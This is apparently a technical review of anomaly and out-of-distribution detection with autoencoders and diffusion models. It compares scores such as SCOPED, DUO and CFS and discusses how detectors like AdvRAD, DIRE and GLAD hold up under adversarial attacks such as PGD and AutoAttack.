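Many of the successful attacks on the capsule network resembled the target class, and attacks succeeded more often between classes that look alike. Qin and colleagues drew their SVHN examples at random, which makes the examples better evidence than a few hand-picked images. But the researchers judged the resemblance themselves and did not report how many altered images people would assign to the new class, so we can't say how much of the 79% consists of real failures.

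Attacks on the ordinary networks also achieved low reconstruction errors, but the resulting images rarely looked like the target class. So an attack can succeed without changing the content. It would have to change the content only if the attacker couldn't steer the encoder and the decoder couldn't reproduce abnormal images, and autoencoders often meet neither condition.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tries to "deflect" attacks on capsule networks by strengthening the attacks' tendency to produce images of the target class. During training, the method feeds each reconstruction back into the classifier and adds a loss that penalizes the classifier for giving it a different class from the input.

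The approach is harder to apply to photographs with backgrounds. Qin and colleagues point out that a code for one object must also reconstruct the rest of the picture, and that two images with similar content can be far apart in ℓ2 distance. Class-conditional flows had a similar problem when photographs replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits.

### Network traffic and industrial systems

Altered network traffic only has to keep doing what the attacker wants, even if it looks different to a person. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes PANDA, a framework that converts sequences of packets into greyscale images. The conversion is reversible, so an attacker can alter the image with a masked version of FGSM and turn it back into packets. These changes manipulate the autoencoder's anomaly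 score without altering what the attack does. This is a more direct counterexample than the image experiments because success doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a picture shows.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, by Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci, examines the same weakness in an autoencoder that monitors a water distribution system. Small changes to the input can make an attack look like normal behaviour. As in Goodge and colleagues' testbed, an attacker can alter the reported data without changing what is happening to the equipment.

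Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji argue in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification* that defences for image classifiers are often insufficient if they rely only on reconstruction error or only on image purification, because a white-box attacker can bypass either one. Their method, DSVDD-AE, combines purification with anomaly detection on the latent code.

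## Which natural outliers do diffusion-based scores miss?

Detectors that use a diffusion model's likelihood or plain reconstruction error tend to miss simple images, such as house numbers among photographs. Newer scores largely fix this on small images. Nearly all of them still often miss outliers that closely resemble the normal data, and on ImageNet they do barely better than guessing on the hardest sets of such outliers.

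### Adding noise and removing it

The basic detector adds noise to an image x up to step t, removes it with the network, and measures how far the result is from the original:

s(x; t) = E‖D(xₜ, t) − x‖²

Here xₜ is the noisy image, D(xₜ, t) is the network's estimate of the clean image, and E averages over the random noise. Some detectors remove the noise in one pass and others in many small steps. The network doesn't need a bottleneck because the noise already limits how much of the image reaches it.

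The noise level therefore matters as much as the bottleneck's width does in an autoencoder. *InvAD* (Sakai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off for inspection photographs. Weak noise lets the model reconstruct defects along with the rest of the image, while strong noise also destroys normal regions and causes false alarms.

Suppose intact parts vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and a scratch shifts a part by 0.5 in the second direction. The best possible denoiser would make these typical errors:

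| Standard deviation of the noise | Error on intact parts | Error on scratched parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Only the middle noise level clearly separates the scratched part from the intact one. At the highest level, the denoiser can't recover the position of even the intact part, so the error is already large and the scratch adds little to it.

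DDPM-OOD (Graham et al., 2023) reconstructs an image from many noise levels instead of one, standardises each error using the errors of normal images at that level, and combines the results. This takes about 350 passes through the network per image.

InvAD detects anomalies without reconstruction. It extracts image features with a pretrained network, then runs a deterministic version of the generation process backwards to turn them into noise in three steps. Features of normal images should end up as ordinary Gaussian noise. Sakai and colleagues found that the likelihood of this noise often ranked anomalies as more normal than intact parts, so they score the noise's length at each position in the image instead.

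### Likelihood as a sum of denoising errors

A diffusion model's ELBO is also built from denoising errors. The bound compares each of the model's denoising steps with the ideal step. If both are Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The means differ only because the network predicts the noise imperfectly, so

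−log p(x) ≤ Σₜ wₜ·E‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖² + constant

where ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction and the constant hardly depends on the image. Training often sets every weight wₜ to 1, as Sakai and colleagues do, which gives a simpler loss than the exact bound.

The exact weights give more weight to errors in fine detail. They count squared errors in the predicted noise equally over equal steps in the logarithm of the noise strength. An error in the predicted noise is the error in the clean image divided by the noise strength, so a pixel error of a given size counts 100 times as much when the noise is a tenth as strong. Weak noise hides only fine detail, and smooth images have little fine detail for the model to get wrong.

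### What else to measure

*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compares several diffusion-based scores, with results for the older ones taken from the 2024 paper on DiffPath. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as normal data, then the average over nine pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The last column gives the number of passes through the network.

| Method | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Average of nine pairs | Passes |
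|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 9.1% | 57.4% | 52.1% | 65.2% | 1,000 |
| Likelihood corrected for complexity | 92.1% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 45.9% | 1,000 |
| DDPM-OOD | 39.0% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 74.2% | 350 |
| LMD | 99.2% | 55.7% | 60.4% | 86.8% | 10,000 |
| MSMA | 95.7% | 100% | 61.5% | 92.8% | 10 |
| DiffPath | 91.0% | 89.7% | 59.0% | 91.8% | 10 |
| SCOPED | 81.4% | 94.0% | 47.7% | 89.2% | 4 |

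Diffusion likelihoods, like flow likelihoods, fail to detect house numbers (SVHN) as outliers when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. Subtracting each image's compressed size fixes this but ruins detection when the datasets are swapped. With SVHN as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the AUROC falls from 99.0% to 8.0%.

LMD, which Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, hides part of the image, has the model fill it in, and compares the result with the original. MSMA records the length of the predicted noise at ten noise levels and checks whether the ten numbers are typical of normal images. DiffPath summarises how the network's predictions change as the image moves towards noise. SCOPED measures the slope and curvature of the log-density.

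None of these methods separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC above 62%.

### SCOPED step by step

SCOPED uses a general property of smooth densities. The score function, ∇log p(x), is the slope of the log-density. Under standard conditions, its average squared length over samples from p equals the average downward curvature of log p. Barkley and colleagues therefore compute the ratio of the two at a single noisy image:

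T(x) = ‖∇log pₜ(xₜ)‖² / (−Tr ∇²log pₜ(xₜ))

For a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance σ² in every direction, T is ‖x‖²/(dσ²). It is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the density's peak. In 3,072 dimensions, its standard deviation over samples is about 0.026. SCOPED is thus a kind of typicality test that doesn't need the density.

The image detector works as follows:

1. Take a diffusion model trained on CelebA. If two datasets have different resolutions, shrink the sharper images to the lower resolution, then enlarge both sets to the model's input size. Otherwise, a difference in blur could give the outliers away.
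2. Add noise to the image at step t = 1 and, separately, at t = 300.
3. At each step, run the network once and divide its predicted noise by −√(1−ᾱₜ). This gives the score function.
4. Draw a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Compute Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the score function, and take the dot product v·Jv. Its average over draws of v is the trace in the formula, and one draw is often enough.
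5. Compute T, adding a small constant to the denominator, and multiply it by the sign of the sum of the score function's entries.
6. Beforehand, do the same for normal images and fit a smooth density h to their values at each step. The novelty score is −log h(T), and the detector keeps the larger of the two scores.

Computing Jv costs about as much as another pass through the network, which makes four passes in total.

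The sign in step 5 has no obvious role in the theory, since both parts of the ratio are already positive for a Gaussian, but it greatly affects the results. In one set of tests with steps 1 and 300, removing it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 46.8% to 86.3%, but lowered it for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 92.4% to 60.2%. Barkley and colleagues keep the sign because it improves the average. They chose the noise levels using only normal data, but comparing results with and without the sign requires outliers.

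The best noise level also varies from one outlier set to another. These are AUROCs for SCOPED at a single step, with CIFAR-10 as normal data:

| Step | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 88.5% | 76.8% |
| 200 | 96.4% | 28.0% | 75.6% |
| 300 | 77.4% | 86.7% | 46.0% |

Choosing the best step for each pair with hindsight would raise the nine-pair average to 94.4%, compared with 88.4% for step 300 throughout.

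### Does the preference for simple images return?

Plain reconstruction error, like likelihood, can rate outliers as more normal than the normal data. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, used only the squared denoising error and measured an AUROC of 14.8% with CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as outliers. When the datasets were swapped, the AUROC was 99.3%, so the effect is as one-sided as it is in flows.

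Results for DDPM-OOD on the first pair are harder to reconcile. Barkley and colleagues report an AUROC of 39.0%, while Javid and colleagues report 94.4%. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the method in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* and got 13.2%. Differences in the networks and other implementation details could explain the spread. The re-implementation uses squared pixel error, and its result is close to the 14.8% that Javid and colleagues found with the same measure, so the inversion seems reliable, at least for squared error.

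Javid and colleagues explain it by splitting the average difference in error between outliers q and normal images p into two parts:

gap = (E_q‖x − D_q‖² − E_p‖x − D_p‖²) + E_q‖D_q − D_p‖²

D_p and D_q are the best possible denoisers for each distribution. The part in brackets compares how hard each kind of image is for its own denoiser. The last term, which can't be negative, is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. If normal photographs have an error of 10 with their own denoiser, and house numbers have an error of 4 with theirs plus 2 for the mismatch, the house numbers score as more normal because their total error is only 6. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity for likelihood has the same structure, with entropy in place of denoising difficulty.

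Javid and colleagues checked this with a second denoiser trained on the house numbers in SVHN. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as normal data, the mismatch cancelled only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage.

As with likelihood, model error may still be part of the cause. If CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset don't overlap, a perfect CIFAR-10 denoiser would turn a slightly noisy house number into something close to a CIFAR-10 image, but the trained denoiser restores the house number.

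When the noise is very strong, the best a denoiser can do is return the average normal image, so each image's error is its squared distance from that average. Outliers that vary less around a similar mean, such as low-contrast images, therefore get lower errors than normal images. Nalisnick and colleagues derived the same condition for flows.

Outliers can score as normal even when they aren't simpler than normal images. Suppose normal data lie on two parallel sheets, at heights −1 and 1, and the outliers lie halfway between them, at 0. Strong noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts a height near 0. That prediction is almost exactly right for the outliers and wrong by about 1 for normal points. Under weak noise, the denoiser's error is smaller for normal points than for the outliers.

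### DUO's measure of sensitivity

In the two-sheet example, a point halfway between the sheets still gives itself away, because a small push in either direction changes which sheet the denoiser favours. DUO looks for this kind of sensitivity inside the network. It nudges the noisy image x̃ a distance δ = 0.1 forwards and backwards along 32 random directions v, and records how the activations φ of one intermediate layer respond:

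r = (φ(x̃ + δv) − φ(x̃ − δv)) / 2δ

The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the 32 responses. These eigenvalues measure the strength of the three dominant patterns among the responses. DUO combines the scores from three noise levels, puts sensitivity and reconstruction error on the same scale, and takes their weighted average.

Javid and colleagues choose the layer and the weight using rotated and flipped normal images in place of real outliers. The table shows some AUROCs from their ablation.

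| Normal data | Outliers | Reconstruction alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 14.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 12.2% | 89.9% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 69.7% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 86.1% | 99.5% |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 70.4% | 85.6% | 89.7% |

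EigenScore, the best earlier method in the comparison, measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image and averaged 83.8%. DUO averaged 5.9 percentage points higher, and sensitivity alone provides 1.8 of those points. DUO is also faster, taking 0.28 seconds per image compared with 9.48 for EigenScore.

Each test used only 500 normal images and 500 outliers, so an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of almost two points, and small differences on a single pair could easily be due to chance.

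DUO's worst failure in the table, faces against CIFAR-100, comes partly from its settings. When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using separate CelebA images, the AUROC rose from 54.4% to 76.9%.

### How much comes from the network?

Papers on diffusion detectors often change the network along with the score, but Rouzoumka and colleagues compared several scores on the same networks, with matched noise levels and test images. They used two network designs, improved-diffusion and EDM, and trained each on either CIFAR-10 or CelebA. They then used a single network for all three normal datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA).

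CFS, the paper's own score, adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once, and takes the mean and standard deviation of every channel in one encoder layer and one decoder layer as features. The novelty score is the average squared distance of these features from their means on normal images, with each squared distance divided by that feature's variance on those images. GEPC, an earlier method from the same team, checks whether the network's output stays consistent when the image is flipped or rotated. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 12 pairs.

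| Score | Improved, CIFAR-10 | EDM, CIFAR-10 | Improved, CelebA | EDM, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 55.0% | 55.9% | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| GEPC | 61.6% | 77.4% | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| DiffPath | 77.8% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| MSMA | 79.2% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| CFS | 88.7% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 92.8% |

On any one network, the best score beats the worst by more than 30 points, so the choice of score matters. But CFS beats its closest rival by only 3 to 14 points, and changing the network moves a score's average by 3 to 16. A reported gain of a few points could come entirely from the network. Rouzoumka and colleagues also re-implemented the rival methods themselves, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

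The matched test did not include SCOPED or EigenScore, and it predates DUO. Javid and colleagues tested DUO under EigenScore's protocol, using the same diffusion models where possible, so DUO's gain over EigenScore is probably due mostly to the score itself. DUO's lead over DiffPath is less informative, because they ran DiffPath with one network trained on CelebA and DUO with a separate network for each normal dataset.

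Results on the same pair of datasets can depend heavily on the network's training data. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CelebA as outliers, CFS on EDM reached 46.8% when the network had trained on CIFAR-10 and 95.7% when it had trained on CelebA. The second network had already learned from faces, so the outliers were new only relative to the CIFAR-10 reference images. SCOPED's 94.0% and DiffPath's 89.7% on this pair also come from networks trained on CelebA. With an ImageNet-trained network, DiffPath's published figure is 50.2%.

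CFS works only with weak noise. On improved-diffusion trained on CIFAR-10, its average fell from 88.7% to 49.7% when Rouzoumka and colleagues used strong noise. Scoring the same EDM features by distance to their nearest neighbours instead raised the average from about 92% to 95%. Good features seem to matter more than a model of the density, as with the pretrained encoders Ding and colleagues tested.

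### Near and far outliers

Far outliers differ in kind from the normal data, while near outliers, such as photographs of other object classes, differ only in subtler ways. The table gives AUROCs from the 2026 papers. The CFS figures are for a version that uses only the decoder layer.

| Normal data | Outliers | Type | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (human faces) | AFHQ (animal faces) | Far | DUO | 99.9% |
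| ImageNet | SVHN | Far | DUO | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | DUO | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | CFS | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | DUO | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | DUO | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | Near | CFS | 66.1% |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | Near | CFS | 53.4% |

NINCO and SSB-hard contain objects from outside ImageNet's classes. MSMA and DiffPath do worse than CFS on both, scoring no more than 60% on NINCO and about 51% on SSB-hard. The Diffusion Transformer tested by Li and colleagues failed badly on textures. These are now much easier to detect, though the two results in the table come from different test set-ups.

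DUO's 87.6% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is unusually high. EigenScore reaches 88.0% on this pair, but no other method in the comparison by Javid and colleagues exceeds 62%. The best result in the matched comparison is 69.7%, for the decoder-only CFS. Neither DUO nor EigenScore has a matched result, so part of their lead could come from the network.

High scores on near outliers can also have a trivial cause. DiffPath separates CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 99.3%, but from CIFAR-100 with only 55.4%, although both outlier sets show everyday objects. TinyImageNet pictures are shrunk from 64×64 to 32×32 pixels for this test, so DiffPath may be detecting the resizing.

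Some near outliers closely resemble examples already in the normal data. Javid and colleagues also applied DUO to recordings of simulated robots, using models trained on everything a half-trained controller did while learning. DUO detected random behaviour almost perfectly, but scored between 51% and 58% on recordings of the half-trained controller itself, since the normal data already contained similar behaviour.

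## Do diffusion-based scores withstand attack?

Diffusion-based scores withstood small attacks fairly well in one factory-inspection study, but similar scores have failed almost completely in other tests. In 2024, Cao and colleagues reported that their diffusion detector stayed above 80% AUROC on average under attacks that reduced flow-based detectors such as CFlow and FastFlow to nearly 0. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), Jiang, Yi and colleagues attacked detectors that use reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated images, and reversed nearly all their classifications. There appears to be no published attack on the diffusion scores that detect general outliers, such as images from another dataset.

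### Repairing the defect and the perturbation together

AdvRAD, a detector by Cao and colleagues, uses a diffusion model trained on photographs of intact parts. It adds noise to a new photograph up to step 100 of 1,000, removes the noise in a single pass through the network, and compares the result with the original.

The method doesn't need to distinguish a defect from an attacker's perturbation. On a scratched part, the noise should cover both, and the network should replace both with intact surface. The photograph still shows the scratch, so the reconstruction error stays high. On an intact part, only the perturbation is removed, so the error stays low.

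AdvRAD turns the comparison into a novelty score as follows:

1. Make copies of the photograph and its reconstruction at a half, a quarter and an eighth of their size.
2. At each of the four sizes, square the difference at every pixel and average over the colours.
3. Enlarge the error maps to full size, average them and smooth the result.
4. Subtract the average error map of the normal training images and take the largest absolute difference anywhere in the image.

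If the attacker can't change the reconstruction, a small perturbation hardly lowers the error at a clear defect. Suppose a scratch differs from the repaired surface by 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, for a squared error of 0.09. Moving those pixels 2/255 closer to the repaired surface lowers the error only to 0.085, so to hide the scratch, the attacker has to make the network reproduce it. A faint stain that differs by 0.02 is much easier to hide, because the same change cuts its error from 0.0004 to 0.00015.

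### Does the noise cover the perturbation?

Cao and colleagues use a linear noise schedule. If it has the usual endpoints (0.0001 and 0.02) and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noisy image at step 100 is

x₁₀₀ ≈ 0.947·x₀ + 0.321·noise

On this scale, a perturbation of 2/255 becomes 0.0157, and the factor of 0.947 shrinks it to 0.0149. The noise is therefore about 22 times as strong as the perturbation at each pixel. For a perturbation of 8/255, the noise is only about 5 times as strong.

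This ratio overstates the protection, because the noise is independent at each pixel while the attacker can coordinate changes across the whole image. A change of 2/255 to every value of a 256×256 colour image has a length of 3.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.17. The perturbation is therefore about 20 standard deviations long along its own direction, and a network that responded to that exact pattern could still detect it. Whether AdvRAD resists an attack depends on how its denoiser responds to such patterns, which only experiments can show.

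The experiments suggest that more noise helps against attacks. Under attack with a budget of 2/255, AdvRAD averaged 91.7% on four product categories when the noise stopped at step 50, 96.9% at step 100 and 97.3% at step 200. But on clean images from all 15 categories, the average fell from 93.9% at step 100 to 87.9% at step 300. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues switched to a cosine schedule, which adds about half as much noise by step 100, by the same kind of calculation. AUROC under attack fell from 92.1% to 88.4%, while clean AUROC hardly changed.

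### AdvRAD under attack

The main tests used PGD with a budget of 2/255 on both normal and defective parts.

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| VisA | 96.3% | 81.3% |
| BTAD | 93.2% | 87.8% |

Scores under attack differ widely between products, which the averages don't show. On MVTec AD, AdvRAD scored 99.6% under attack on metal grids and 97.8% on leather, but only 53.5% on capsules, 39.0% on pills and 38.9% on cables. Cables were already difficult before the attack, at 79.2%, but pills had scored 94.4%, so a high clean score doesn't guarantee a high score under attack.

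AdvRAD draws new noise every time it scores an image, so an attack tuned to one draw may fail on the next. Cao and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that averages the gradient over 20 draws at each step, which lowered the VisA average from 81.3% to 73.9%. Results for the four kinds of circuit board fell by 1.6 to 6.3 points, but those for cashews fell from 72.4% to 51.2% and those for candles from 63.3% to 46.2%. With a much smaller ℓ2 budget of 0.2, averaging the gradient lowered the overall result by less than a point, to 87.3%.

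BPDA, an attack that approximates steps too hard to differentiate, did less damage than PGD, leaving AdvRAD at 88.3% on MVTec AD. This is not surprising, because AdvRAD reconstructs the image in a single pass, so ordinary gradients are already available. The single pass is also mildly reassuring, because it means PGD can't have failed due to the difficulty of differentiating through a long chain of denoising steps.

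AutoAttack, which combines several gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the score, was considerably stronger. Cao and colleagues ran its standard version and the version designed for randomised defences on four MVTec AD categories.

| Category | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.6% | 96.9% | 76.5% | 73.4% |
| Grid | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
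| Toothbrush | 100% | 95.8% | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| Wood | 98.3% | 95.2% | 72.3% | 64.8% |
| Average | 99.5% | 96.9% | 80.1% | 75.6% |

PGD missed much of the damage an attacker can do to AdvRAD's results on bottles, toothbrushes and wood. These categories were also among its best. If all 15 categories lost another 21 points, as these did on average, the MVTec AD result would be about 60% instead of 81.1%. This rough extrapolation suggests that 81.1% is too high.

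However, an attacker who only wants to hide defects might achieve less than these figures imply. The score is the largest deviation anywhere in the image, so raising the error in one spot is enough to cause a false alarm, while hiding a defect requires lowering the error everywhere the defect shows. In plain autoencoders, attacks on normal images did most of the damage. Cao and colleagues did not measure attacks that hide defects separately from attacks that cause false alarms.

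### A guarantee for very small changes

Cao and colleagues also adapted randomised smoothing, a technique that can prove that no attack within a certain size will succeed. The detector scores many copies of the image, each with extra Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If a share p of the copies falls on one side of the threshold, and p is above one half, the verdict should hold against any ℓ2 change shorter than

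R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32.

The theorem as stated concerns the average score, but the argument behind it covers the majority verdict. If 60% of the copies score just above the threshold and the rest score far below it, most copies count as anomalous even though the average score is below the threshold. The guarantee would hold for a detector that used the median score.

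The table shows the AUROC that Cao and colleagues certify, meaning that no change within the given radius should push it lower.

| Category | σ = 0.125, no attack | σ = 0.125, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, no attack | σ = 0.25, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.9% | 92.0% | 66.5% | 12.4% |
| Grid | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Toothbrush | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Wood | 98.3% | 84.8% | 96.0% | 66.7% |

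More noise gives a larger certified radius but can hide the defects, as it did with bottles, where AUROC fell from 99.9% to 66.5% before any attack.

Even the larger radius, 0.2, is tiny. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 256×256 image, moves each value by about a ninth of one pixel level. The 2/255 attacks can be 17 times as long, or about 3.5. Certifying that length would take noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1.5 even if 99% of the noisy copies agreed, and that is more than the whole range from black to white.

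### Other ways to use a diffusion model

Diffusion-based reconstruction isn't always robust to attack. AnoDDPM, which Wyatt and colleagues designed in 2022 to find brain tumours, works much like AdvRAD but adds simplex noise, a smoothly varying pattern, instead of independent noise at each pixel. Cao and colleagues gave it the same one-pass reconstruction and attacked it on MVTec AD. Its AUROC fell from 83.2% to 35.3%, and from 84.0% to 23.1% with AdvRAD's scoring rule. A likely reason is that smooth noise hides large shapes but leaves a perturbation's fine pixel-to-pixel pattern visible.

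A diffusion model can also clean the image before a separate detector scores it. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, cleans images this way to protect classifiers. Cao and colleagues placed it before CFA, the most accurate of the ordinary inspection detectors they tested, and varied the amount of noise DiffPure added. The table gives averages for MVTec AD.

| Noise steps | Clean | Attacked |
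|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 63.0% | 49.6% |

Much of the perturbation survives if the purifier uses few steps, but if it uses many, it also repairs the defects, and CFA receives an image of an apparently intact part. In one example, it erased the colour defects from a piece of leather. No setting solved both problems, and the best result under attack was 53.2%. AdvRAD uses the same number of noise steps and reaches 81.1%, because it compares the repaired image with the original instead of discarding the original.

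Purification did better than AdvRAD on a few products. On cables, it reached 63.4% under attack with 300 steps, compared with AdvRAD's 38.9%. But adding noise only during training barely helped CFA, which averaged 2.7% under attack on the four categories in the AutoAttack test.

### Detectors of generated images

Jiang and colleagues studied a different task, telling real photographs from diffusion-generated images. Diffusion models usually reconstruct generated images more accurately than real ones. A low error therefore suggests that an image is generated, whereas in novelty detection a high error suggests that an input is novel.

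The attacks targeted three detectors. DIRE turns an image into noise and back with a deterministic process, then gives the pixel-by-pixel error to a trained classifier. LaRE² also uses a trained classifier, but it adds random noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well a diffusion model predicts that noise. AEROBLADE compresses and restores the image with an image generator's autoencoder, without any diffusion, then applies a threshold to the difference between the original and restored images.

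Each test used 5,000 real images and 5,000 from one of four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector and a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in all 12 combinations of detector and generator. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack did more than remove the detectors' ability to distinguish the images; it made them label almost every real image as generated and almost every generated image as real.

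Random noise of the same maximum size as the attack lowered accuracy far less. With this noise, DIRE was still about 85% accurate on FLUX images, and LaRE² about 75%. Images crafted against one detector also lowered the accuracy of others. When both the detection method and the generator differed, accuracy averaged about 50%, mostly because the detector put every image into the same class.

### Two failed defences

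Jiang and colleagues first tried purification with the same generator that had made the fake images. In most settings, accuracy on attacked images stayed near 50%. They argue that the perturbation survives because purification closely resembles the reconstruction that the attack was designed to withstand.

Purification also reduced accuracy on images that had not been attacked, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. These detectors rely on slight reconstruction errors, which purification removes, much as it removed the defects that CFA was supposed to find.

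Adversarial training also failed, with one exception. The table gives accuracy after training. AEROBLADE is absent because it has no classifier to train.

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

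To save computation, Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE's classifier on altered error maps, whereas the final attack altered the images. A defence trained on the full attack might do better, so the zeros don't prove that adversarial training can't protect DIRE. LaRE²'s classifier receives the image as well as the error map, which may explain part of its 90.3% on FLUX.

Their explanation for the failures is that the reconstruction error is small compared with the change an attacker can cause in it. They measure

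ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

where φ(x) is the original error map and φ(x′) is the map after the attack. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the map by nearly as much as the map's entire length. For LaRE² it was lower, and adversarial training lowered it further. Robust accuracy was highest on FLUX, where ρ was small.

This account is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a few detectors and generators. A low ρ could also result from robustness rather than cause it, since any defence that limits how an attacker can change the error map will lower ρ.

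### Why did AdvRAD do better?

No experiment has tested AdvRAD and these detectors under the same conditions, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

AdvRAD was tested against changes of 2/255, while Jiang and colleagues mainly used 8/255. A smaller budget would not have prevented DIRE and AEROBLADE from failing, since DIRE also collapsed at smaller budgets and AEROBLADE kept only about 20% accuracy at 1/255.

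Randomness doesn't explain the contrast either. DIRE and AEROBLADE are deterministic, which makes them easier to attack, but LaRE² adds random noise and still fell to nearly 0%. AnoDDPM is random too. AdvRAD's result on VisA fell by 7.4 points when the attacker averaged over its noise, so randomness accounts for some, but not most, of its apparent robustness.

The size of the reconstruction error probably matters more. A repaired scratch leaves a large error in one place, which a change of two pixel levels can barely reduce directly. The difference between a real and a generated image is a faint pattern over the whole picture, closer in size to the perturbation. If this is right, AdvRAD should do worst on subtle defects. Grouping defects by how much they differ from the repaired surface would be an easy test, but the published averages by product don't settle it.

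The tasks also differ, because each AdvRAD model is trained on one product photographed in a consistent way, while the detectors of generated images must handle ImageNet photographs of almost anything. AdvRAD's denoiser therefore learns only a narrow range of appearances for an intact part. DIRE and LaRE² also pass their reconstruction errors through a trained classifier, which gives an attacker another network to exploit.

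But diffusion detectors can still fail under attack on inspection tasks. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked GLAD, a diffusion detector that had scored 99.3% on MVTec AD and 99.5% on VisA. After 1,000 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255, its scores fell to 11.8% and 8.6%. *GLAD* (2024) is also designed to turn anomalous regions into normal ones, and it sets the number of denoising steps separately for each image. Its scores may have collapsed because of this design or because the attack budget was four times as large as the one used against AdvRAD. At 8/255, AdvRAD's noise would be only about five times as strong as the perturbation at each pixel, so its results at 2/255 may not hold.

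Detectors that don't reconstruct anything can reach similar robustness. Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer on normal images and artificial defects. It scored 71.1% on MVTec AD at 8/255, though only 88.1% on clean images. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach with a convolutional network. At AdvRAD's budget of 2/255, that network scored 75.1% under 1,000 PGD steps from ten random starting points and 77.0% under AutoAttack, both averaged over all 15 categories. AdvRAD's 81.1% is higher, but it was measured under a weaker kind of attack, which AutoAttack later outdid.

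One of Mirzaei and colleagues' results looks wrong. On carpets, their AUROC rises from 60.7% on clean images to 84.9% after an attack designed to lower it. Either the attack failed badly on this category or the table contains an error.

### What nobody has attacked yet

No later paper appears to test AdvRAD with an adaptive attack. Both 2025 papers on adversarially trained detectors leave it out of their main comparisons. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, describe AdvRAD's robustness as inherent in denoising, but they don't test that claim. The large gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results is a good reason to test it.

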